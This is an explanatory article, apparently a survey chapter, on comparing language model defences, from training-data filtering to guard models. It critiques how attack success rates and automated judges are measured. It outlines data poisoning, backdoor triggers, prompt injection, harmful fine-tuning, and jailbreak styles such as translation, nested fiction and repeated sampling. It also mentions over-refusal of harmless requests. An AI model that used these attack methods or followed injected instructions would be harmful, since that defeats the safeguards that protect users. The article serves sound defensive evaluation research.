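# Standardised benchmarks for comparing language model defences from pre-training to deployment

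## Defences at each stage of a model's life, and how they are tested

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Those collections contain dangerous knowledge as well as useful knowledge, and a model that follows instructions can also follow harmful ones. Developers therefore use defences, sometimes called safeguards or mitigations, which are measures meant to reduce harmful or attacker-chosen behaviour by the model or the system around it. An attack is a deliberate attempt to cause that behaviour despite the defences.

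A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that results from different groups can be compared. Several benchmarks cover particular kinds of defence, but comparing defences across a model's whole life, from the collection of training text to daily use, is much harder. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing combinations of defences, attributes this difficulty to experimental settings that vary widely between studies and a lack of metrics that fit different techniques.

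### One model, four stages

Suppose a company is building a general-purpose chat model. It plans to offer the model online and may also release it for download.

In pre-training, the first stage, the company gathers hundreds of millions of documents, mostly from the web, and trains the network to predict them. The corpus will contain material the company would rather the model never learned. Strangers wrote most of the corpus, so an attacker can plant documents there, which researchers call data poisoning. One common aim of poisoning is to create a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes a backdoored model F\* as giving the normal answer to a clean input, F\*(x) = y, and the attacker's answer to an input with the trigger, F\*(x\*) = y\*. Tests that use only clean inputs will therefore miss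 the backdoor. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the model's size.

The main defence against unwanted knowledge at the pre-training stage is filtering, in which the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone make weapons. A keyword list let through about 92% of the pre-training documents without further review. In the two-step version, a small classifier then read the documents the list had caught and decided which to drop, using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Developers cannot be sure of catching every relevant document in a corpus that size, and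 Bengio and colleagues note early evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

A newly pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline to answer them. Alignment training teaches it to do both. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely, including refusals of harmful requests. An attacker who can corrupt the ratings can corrupt the resulting model. Far more people are in a position to try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Developers counter jailbreaks with adversarial training, in which they write or generate such prompts themselves and train the model to refuse them. Hashemi Natanzi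 and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that in all training of this sort, the model can learn the surface form of a refusal and then fail when someone rephrases the request or keeps up the pressure over several turns.

Next, other people fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller data set, usually to suit it to some task. (The developer's own fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions belongs with alignment training.) A customer may upload data for the company to train on, or, if the company has released the weights, the numbers that determine the model's outputs, anyone may download them and train the model themselves. Either route allows tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal representations in a way that weakens its defences. Tampering can be accidental. O'Brien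 and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Releasing the weights makes the problem permanent because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, a developer cannot recall them.

A defence for the upload case comes from Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*. Before the customer's data arrives, the provider trains the model into a state where harmful examples exert little pull on its weights. During fine-tuning, the provider then scores each example by comparing two probabilities that the model assigns:

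r = log [ π(answer in the example | prompt) / π(stock refusal | prompt) ]

For a harmful request, a well-aligned model assigns a higher probability to the refusal than to the compliant answer, so r is low and the example has little weight in the update. For a maths problem, the compliant answer is more likely than the refusal, so r is high and the example has more weight, and this effect grows as training continues.

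At deployment the model answers users and often reads web pages, emails and the output of other software. Attackers use jailbreaks at this stage, though the defence against them may date from alignment training. They also use prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the term more broadly to include instructions typed by the user, and call the hidden kind indirect. In developers' own figures for models released up to mid-2025, collected by Bengio and colleagues, prompt injection succeeded within ten tries about half the time.

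The typical deployment defence is a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts or responses against a policy. Many systems use one for prompts and another for responses. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, explain that checking prompts is not enough because a harmless question about pesticide toxicity can draw a response that turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. A classifier that has read only the question cannot detect this. Their guard scores the response token by token so that the application can cut it off. Checking everything this closely costs money, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that runs its expensive classifier only on content an earlier check has flagged. Several defences around one model make up a stack. Developers stack defences, an approach also called defence-in-depth, in the hope that one layer will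 stop what another misses.

### How many stages there are

Surveys divide a model's life into very different numbers of stages. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal use two, separating attacks during training from attacks on a trained model. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) has three: training, inference (the model responding to prompts) and deployment (its integration into applications). *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers data preparation, pre-training, post-training, deployment and commercial use. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count eight stages. They treat packaging, retrieval and agents' tools separately because, they argue, "poisoning" a training corpus is not the same thing as "poisoning" a tool's description. *A Security-Oriented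 Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 stages. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) divides fine-tuning alone into three.

All of these schemes classify threats, and a security team drawing up a checklist may well want 32 categories. Someone comparing defences needs fewer, because otherwise almost every defence would have its own category. Batzolis and colleagues offer a usable rule of thumb, which is to begin a new stage when the people with access, the things exposed to them, or the manner of access change enough to alter the security problem. Applying that rule coarsely to defence tests gives four stages. In pre-training, the attacker can add text to a corpus. In alignment training, the attacker has to reach the examples and ratings that shape behaviour. In fine-tuning, the attacker supplies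 the training data or holds the weights. At deployment, the attacker supplies only text for the model to read.

The distinction between alignment training and fine-tuning matters most here because it separates training that the developer controls from training that somebody else directs. Schemes with a single training phase miss this distinction. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on harmful fine-tuning, keeps it and sorts defences into pre-training, alignment, fine-tuning and post-fine-tuning. Post-fine-tuning defences repair a model that someone has already fine-tuned, and can be grouped with fine-tuning defences. Some attacks fit poorly into four stages. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify a doctored model file on a public download site as a supply-chain problem, but a four-stage scheme puts it under fine-tuning because the attacker has changed the weights.

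Research effort is uneven across the stages. Among the papers that De Maio and colleagues reviewed, 39 dealt with inference, 18 with training and 10 with deployment. They chose their topics partly because they were neglected, so the counts are only a rough guide to the overall distribution.

### The parts of a test

Any test of a defence needs a model, a threat model, a set of attacks, a judge, a safety score and a utility score. The main experiment in *Antibody* clearly includes all six.

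The model is Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. The threat model describes the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources; here the attacker can only submit a training file with harmful examples mixed in. The attack file contains 1,000 examples, of which 80% are school maths problems and 20% are harmful requests with compliant answers. After fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues gave the model 699 malicious prompts. They used an automatic moderation model as the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The safety score is the share of responses that the judge flagged as harmful, which was 1.24% with the defence and 23.94% without it. Utility is how well the model does legitimate tasks. Here it is accuracy on maths problems, which was 15.07% with the defence and 10.90% without it.

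With that combination of parts, the defence looks nearly perfect and even seems to help with the maths. It did worse when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the maths problems with general instructions, used a smaller file, and made 100 passes through the data instead of 20. The judge then flagged 24.18% of responses from the same model with the same defence, compared with 11.44% for Lisa, an earlier defence that had come second on the maths data.

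A threat model also has to specify what the defender can do, and papers on the same attack differ on this. Nguyen and colleagues give the provider full control of the fine-tuning process. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the provider controls only the alignment training before fine-tuning, never sees the customer's data, and does not know how much of it is harmful. Both papers present defences against harmful fine-tuning, but the second addresses a harder problem, and comparing only their final percentages would hide this difference.

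Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the judge finds that the attack succeeded. The choice between counting attempts and counting goals makes a large difference to the rate. Some studies report the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. To assess utility, many studies also measure over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests. Without this measure, a model that refused everything would look very safe.

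### Three scores that no one can rank

Guard models have a scoring tradition of their own, borrowed from the testing of classifiers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) is typical. Its developers ran a family of guards over public collections of prompts and responses that already carried safety labels, and reported F1, a single number that combines precision P (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe) with recall R (the share of unsafe items that the guard flags):

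F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table sets the largest of these guards beside the training-data filter and the fine-tuning defence.

| Defence | Stage where it acts | What the test puts it up against | Safety score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Pre-training | An attacker who holds the weights and trains them on about 300 million tokens of biology text, over 10,000 steps | Accuracy on questions that stand in for bioweapons knowledge; lower is better, and guessing earns 25% on the four-option questions | Accuracy on general tests of knowledge and reasoning |
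| *Antibody* (Nguyen and colleagues) | Alignment training and fine-tuning | A customer who uploads 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful | Share of 699 responses flagged as harmful: 1.24%; lower is better | Accuracy on the customer's task |
| Qwen3Guard, 8-billion-parameter version (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) | Deployment | Fixed collections of labelled prompts | Average F1 on English prompts: 90.0; higher is better | None apart from F1, which false alarms lower |

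These scores cannot be converted into a single ranking of defences. The first measures the knowledge in a model, the second measures what a model will output, and the third measures how often a separate guard model's labels match those from humans or machines. The attackers differ just as much. In the first test, the attacker has the model's weights and a great deal of computing time. In the second, the attacker can only upload data, and in the third, nobody adapts their attacks to the guard.

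Running all three defences through one of these tests would not settle the comparison either. A filtered model has no F1 score because it does not classify anything. A guard offers no protection once someone has downloaded the weights and runs them without it. Filtering removes knowledge from the model but does not stop it from using knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on the dangerous questions when also given a passage containing the answer.

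Qwen3Guard's average score of 90.0 uses the better of two modes for each test collection. The guard has a third label, "controversial", and the user decides whether to treat such cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, while on ToxicChat it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Someone running the guard on live traffic has to pick a mode without knowing which collection the next prompt will resemble. In either mode alone, the same scores average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 that the report gives for a rival guard, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

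If the company plans to release its chat model's weights, it can largely ignore guards and should care most about defences that survive further training by others. If it keeps the weights private, a guard may be the cheapest protection. Filtering has to happen before pre-training, the most expensive step, so the company must commit to it early without being sure it will help. Most likely it will want some combination of defences. Their separate scores are a poor guide to how they will perform together, because two defences may cover each other's gaps or fail on the same attacks, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that current defences rarely compose. The company needs to know how much harm each further defence would prevent, given the ones it already has, how much money it would cost, and how much less useful it would make the model.

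## What an attack success rate measures

A company comparing defences will see the attack success rate more often than any other number. Rates from different studies often measure different quantities, although their shared name and scale make them look comparable. Even two rates that measure the same quantity can rank defences in the wrong order if the judge makes more mistakes on one defence than on the other.

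### Four quantities with one name

Suppose a team chooses 100 harmful goals and uses a jailbreak to make ten attempts at each, producing 1,000 responses. The model refuses 850 times, gives vague, garbled or off-topic answers 90 times, and gives real help 60 times. Those 60 responses fall under 30 of the 100 goals. The team could truthfully report an attack success rate of 15% if it counts every response that isn't a refusal, 6% if it counts only responses that give real help, or 30% if it counts the goals for which at least one attempt got real help.

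The 6% is the share of responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, defines the rate this way:

ASR = (responses under attack that the judge finds in violation) / (all responses evaluated under attack)

As a baseline, the benchmark also measures this share without any attack, because a model may already answer some of the requests.

The 30% is the share of goals on which at least one attempt worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (a different team from the one behind *Antibody*), write it as follows for n goals and up to K attempts at each:

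ASR_K = (1/n) × Σ_i 1[the judge passes at least one of the first K responses to goal i]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The 15% is one minus the refusal rate (RR). *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* uses this version for jailbreaks and detects refusals by searching each response for phrases such as "I cannot":

ASR = 1 − RR

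*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, replaces the phrase list with a classifier but still counts every response that is not a refusal as a success. This version takes little compute, but it counts the 90 useless responses in the invented case as successful attacks, so *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* recommends reporting a measure of the response's content beside it.

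Research on backdoors has a fourth quantity. Many backdoor tests use classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, and the attacker wants the trigger to push the model towards a chosen label. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* counts only inputs that the model labels correctly without the trigger and that do not already have the attacker's label. If N_a inputs meet both conditions, f is the model and t the trigger, then

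ASR = (1/N_a) × Σ_j 1[f(x_j with t added) = attacker's label]

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) instead divides by all test inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target label, including those the model gets wrong anyway. Suppose a model mislabels 40 of 100 positive reviews as negative without the trigger, and the trigger flips 6 of the other 60. The first formula gives 6/60, or 10%. The second gives 46/100, or 46%, if the 40 mislabelled reviews stay negative, so most of the counted successes are ordinary errors. The gap is large for weak models, and the fine-tuning study tested one with only 49.9% accuracy on a two-way choice.

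### Repeated attempts

Giving an attacker more attempts raises the share of goals broken even if the defence and the attack stay exactly as they were. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 90, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the attacker succeeds about 60% of the time. The same defence would therefore have a reported success rate of 1% in a paper that allows one attempt and about 60% in a paper that allows 90. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' figures in which prompt injection succeeded within ten attempts about half the time, which would correspond to roughly 7% per attempt on the same assumptions.

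Those assumptions rarely hold for a whole set of requests. Two models can each have a single-attempt rate of 1% over 100 requests even if, on the first, every request works 1% of the time and, on the second, one request always works and the other 99 never do. After 90 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on about 60% of the requests on the first model and still only 1% on the second. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the rate for 90 attempts from a published single-attempt rate and has to run the attempts to measure it.

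A stricter counting rule lowers the rate instead. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counts a jailbreak only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" all k times it is asked. Going from one verdict to ten lowered the rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack fell from 96% to 80%. Removing the randomness from the judge's output eliminated the drop, so the judge's inconsistency had caused all of it. The set of prompts was very small, so the exact sizes of the drops deserve little weight. Requiring repeated verdicts is a sensible way to filter out noise from the judge, but requiring the model itself to give a harmful response every time would be a poor measure of safety, because an attacker needs only one usable response.

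*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) raises a different objection, that the usual rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that used the whole query budget. It proposes discounting each success by the number of extra steps it took. But the discounted score is still a single number, so a middling value could come from many slow successes or a few quick ones. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues suggest reporting how the share of goals the attacker achieves grows with the number of attempts. This curve is more useful to a company, which can read off the rate at the number of attempts its service would allow before suspending an account.

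### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use ideas from statistics and social science measurement theory to work out when attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. Their argument has five steps.

1. A measured rate describes one particular set of prompts, responses and verdicts. The claim that one system is safer than another goes beyond that set.
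2. The rate can support such a claim only as an estimate of something more general, namely the probability that an attack succeeds in a wider population of cases.
3. Three choices, together with the rule for combining attempts, fix that probability. They are the success criteria (which responses count as undesirable), the distribution of goals (which harmful requests, and in what proportions) and the attack conditions (the attacker's access, information and resources).
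4. Anyone who compares two rates is therefore comparing two probabilities. If a difference between the probabilities would not support the claim, a difference between the rates cannot support it either. Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence.
5. Each rate must also be a sound estimate of its probability, so the prompts have to represent the intended goals and the judge's verdicts have to match the success criteria. This is measurement validity.

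They illustrate the argument with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. If the 65% were instead measured after two years and the 40% after three, no one would accept the result as proof that the new treatment was better, and enrolling more patients would not fix the comparison. An extra year gives patients more time to die, just as extra attempts give an attack more chances to succeed.

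The trial also shows that the coherence requirement is slightly too strict. A comparison made under different conditions can still show which side is better if the side with the harder conditions does better. If more patients survived three years on the new treatment than survived two years on the old one, the new treatment would also be ahead at two years, because survival can only fall with time. Similarly, if an attack achieves 10% of its goals against one defence with 100 attempts at each goal, and 20% against another with a single attempt, the first defence is better against a single attempt, provided that the goals, the attack and the judging are the same. Published comparisons seldom take this form.

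The analogy is less helpful for measurement validity. Deciding whether a response is harmful takes a great deal of judgement, unlike deciding whether a patient has died, so a painkiller trial, in which somebody has to rate the pain, would be a closer match. Doctors can also sample from existing patients, but nobody has a list of the requests that future attackers will send, and attackers may tailor their methods to the defence. Researchers therefore have to choose a distribution of goals and justify that choice.

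Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack far more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The attack that scored 89% drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and kept the most promising one. The other attack got one response per request. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

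To separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steeply as the settings made the output more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others, and a small chance on each attempt makes at least one success likely over 49 attempts. The two invented models above differ in the same way.

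They then sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with highly random output, and got at least one success on 83% of them. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% for a single attempt on that model, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not exactly comparable. A jailbreak that needs 50 attempts should be credited with breaking a defence only if it beats 50 plain repetitions of the request. Testing a defence only against single attempts is lenient.

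Papers sometimes use the same label for different attack success rates, which can mislead readers. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of several jailbreak prompts succeeds. Others use it for the success rate of the single best prompt across all goals. If two prompts each succeed on a different half of the goals, the first rate is 100% and the second is 50%.

Some of the requests are also not harmful. The 160 included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which no reasonable reading of a provider's policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that had probably applied at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported their highest success rates in this category, above 80%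 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had interpreted them as a weakness in the models, but answering a permitted question is not a failure. Comparing categories is also a problem because no one has checked that the requests about crime are as hard to get past a model as the requests about adult content.

### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge alone can change an attack success rate. They ran eight attacks on three small models with downloadable weights (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). Each attack used the same 50 harmful requests on every model, giving 150 cases per attack.

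Their keyword judge passes any response that contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A second judge, a classifier that learned from human preferences between pairs of responses, gives each response a risk score and counts anything above 0.5. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows a written rubric from an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if so, 0 if not), rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is from 1 to 5, and combines the ratings:

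score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so a response rated 3 for both qualities narrowly fails. The table gives the number of successes out of 150 for three of the attacks and for the requests with no attack.

| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into languages with little training text | 144 | 94 | 4 |
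| Wrapping the request in nested fiction | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Rewording the request persuasively | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| No attack | 19 | 2 | 12 |

Translation was the strongest of the eight attacks according to the keyword judge, at 96%, and the weakest according to the rubric judge, at 2.7%. The team read 50 responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. This partly explains the gap, because such a response contains no refusal phrase but also provides no help.

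The classifier found many more successes than the rubric judge for translation and far fewer for fiction and persuasion, so no fixed discount could convert one judge's rates into the other's. This disagreement does not show which judge is right. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues did not check the rubric judge against human labels, and the model behind it was also used to help construct some of the attacks. On the 31 retranslated requests, however, the keyword judge was wrong.

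In a second experiment, they changed the attack budget on Vicuna and kept the rubric judge. Under the original settings, the fiction attack got one response per goal and succeeded on 32% of goals, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When they gave the fiction attack five responses and cut the rewriting attack to a single search of up to five rounds, fiction rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Which of the two attacks looked stronger therefore depended on the budget. The team changed both the number of attempts and their arrangement, and did not repeat the experiment, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed.

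A third experiment used no attack. When Llama 2 gave one response to each of the 50 unaltered requests, it complied with none of them, according to every judge. The team then drew 100 responses to each request at a common default setting. The share of requests with at least one compliant response was 100% by the keyword judge, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric judge. One researcher's informal reading put the true figure at about 42%. If that is roughly right, repeating the unaltered requests was enough to get Llama 2 to comply with about two in five of them.

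These results are evidence about measurement and give no estimate of how often any attack succeeds against current frontier models. They cover only 50 requests and three models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### How well judges agree with people

When judges disagree this much, the obvious remedy is to check which ones match human judgement. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges from the jailbreak literature on two collections of responses with human labels. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, each labelled by three people. JailMeter-Eva has 330 and leaves out refusals, which makes it harder. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from the method of judging.

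JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, did best on both. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, and it wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the unsuccessful responses. The StrongREJECT rubric came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. HarmBench's classifier, the only one of the six trained specifically for this task, reached 88.3% on JailbreakQR. JailbreakBench's judge, which prompts a language model for a single overall verdict, was among the weaker ones.

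A judge's accuracy can reveal little about how well it detects jailbreaks. On JailMeter-Eva, the JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of the 330 responses correctly, but only 73 were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right on 78%. Mu's reported scores imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 successful jailbreaks. These errors partly cancelled out, so it measured an attack success rate of 26%, compared with a true rate of 22%. Comparing only these two rates would make the judge seem accurate.

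Mu's ranking is limited to two English-language collections, one from JADES and the other from JailMeter, another of the six judges. JADES also came first on JailMeter's collection, so its lead is less likely to come from being tested on its own data. Mu ran StrongREJECT and the other prompted judges with a substitute model, so they might do better or worse as originally released.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges to be much less accurate. It used 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were on average barely better than chance. HarmBench's classifier, which had agreed with human labels on 88.3% of JailbreakQR, was right on as few as 45% of one model's responses to plain requests and 58% of another's.

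Much of the contrast probably comes from how the researchers selected responses. People labelled only those that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded easy refusals. They agreed with the judge on just 1,437 of the 6,642. Chance-level accuracy on this set doesn't imply chance-level accuracy across a whole test, and since no one labelled the unflagged responses, the study cannot show how many real successes the judge missed. But some attacks select responses in the same way. One of the five draws up to 10,000 responses to a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. It had the highest success rate in one of the study's comparisons, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful.

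On some kinds of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels, so polling several judges would not have solved the problem.

### How a judge's errors can reverse a ranking

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that an imperfect judge will report on average. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR be the judge's sensitivity, meaning the share of real successes that it flags, and FPR its false positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Then

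reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Take two invented defences. The same judge assesses both but makes different errors on each.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate of the attack | 5% | 10% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| Real successes flagged | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.80 × 10% = 8.0% |
| Failures wrongly flagged | 0.10 × 95% = 9.5% | 0.02 × 90% = 1.8% |
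| Reported success rate | 14.0% | 9.8% |

Defence A lets through half as many attacks as defence B, but B appears safer. Running more prompts would make the results more precise without correcting this error.

The reversal depends on the judge's error rates differing between the defences. If the judge had 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate on both, it would have reported 14% for A and 18% for B. These estimates are inaccurate, but they rank the defences correctly. A correct ranking therefore does not require full measurement validity. It is enough for the judge to have the same error rates on both defences and to flag real successes more often than failures.

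There is good reason to expect unequal errors, because defences change how a model writes and models also differ from one another. Circuit breaking, for example, can make a model produce garbled text instead of a refusal, which a judge trained on fluent responses may misclassify. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe way of responding that both of the study's judges often misclassified as harmful. In the same study, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a language-model judge, with rates of 64% and 36%.

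False positives also matter more as defences improve, so a judge that can tell a weak defence from a strong one may be useless for comparing two strong ones. In the table, about two-thirds of Defence A's reported 14% is false positives. If A stopped every attack, its reported rate would still be 10%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where violations are rare and the relative error from false positives grows in proportion to FPR divided by the true rate.

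### Correcting the rate with human labels

The formula also works in reverse. If people label a sample of the responses, researchers can estimate the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate and solve for the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in this form:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

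For Defence A this is (14 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 5%, and for Defence B it is (9.8 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 10%, which restores the correct order.

In practice, the judge's error rates are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected attack success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, the reported rate is 30%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points then takes about 200 human labels, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of responses.

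Strong defences need more labels. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses for each defence in the invented example. The corrected rates would be 5% for A and 10% for B, with margins of about 7 and 3 points respectively under Lee and colleagues' variance formula. These labels would be enough to show that the raw ranking is unreliable, but not to establish the correct one. Finding 100 harmful responses under Defence A would mean reading about 2,000 at random. But nearly all the uncertainty about A comes from the harmless responses, which are plentiful, and labelling 1,000 of those would shrink its margin to about 2 points. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot round to find out which kind of response most needs labelling.

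*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that measuring the judge's errors once and reusing them to save labels assumes the judge errs alike on every model. Applying Defence A's error rates to Defence B gives (9.8 − 10) / (90 − 10), which is slightly below zero, so the worse defence would look perfect. Labels from a convenient sample can mislead in the same way if that sample is easier to judge than the test. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because dividing by a TPR − FPR close to zero greatly magnifies small errors in the numerator. For judges as poor as those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the corrected rate would be nearly worthless, and the money would be better spent on having people label the test responses directly.

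Human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if researchers treat them as the truth, they estimate the judge's agreement with the labellers, and the labellers' mistakes pass into the corrected rate. The labels also depend on how the labellers define success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people marked a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not work, whereas the StrongREJECT rubric calls for specific and convincing content. Two studies corrected with these different kinds of labels would still measure different things.

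Finally, the correction applies to single responses, but many studies report the share of goals broken within K attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will count about 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 responses each, even if no attack has worked, assuming its mistakes are independent. For such rates, the judge needs to be checked on whole goals, with every attempt included.

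## How strong an attacker the test assumes

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate covers only the attacks the tester tried. A company that sees a 2% success rate against a defence needs to know whether the tester ran a list of old prompts or spent a month looking for a way past the defence.

### Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set is a list of prompts written in advance that testers send unchanged to every model. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for instance, contains more than 1,010 expert-written prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. A low success rate on a fixed set shows that the defence stops those prompts and probably closely similar ones. It is poor evidence about an attacker who changes approach after a refusal.

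In a transferred attack, the tester develops the attack on one model and then tries it on another, as an attacker might who cannot see inside the target but has a similar model to practise on. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, did this with two open models, and the attack succeeded on 15% of harmful requests to the second, Qwen3-8B. A low success rate can mean that the second model is well defended, or only that it differs from the first. The second explanation is becoming more likely for commercial models. Attacks now transfer to them less well because companies' training methods have diverged, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Adam Gleave, co-founder of the AI research non-profit FAR.AI.

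An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or tunes against the particular defence. A low success rate after a serious adaptive effort is the best evidence testing can provide that a defence works. But the rate depends partly on the tester, and someone more skilful or patient might have succeeded.

All three kinds of test share a limit. Let A be the set of attacks that the threat model permits, and s(a) the success rate of attack a. The defence's real weakness is then

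worst-case success rate = max s(a), over all a in A

A tester tries only some of A, so the highest rate in the test may be lower than the worst case but never higher. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attacks give a lower bound on how badly a system can fail, while an upper bound requires a mathematical proof, called a certificate. Researchers have certified some small image classifiers, but the methods have not scaled to large language models. Tests of these models can therefore show that a defence is weak but cannot prove that it is strong.

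### Repeatable tests and strong tests

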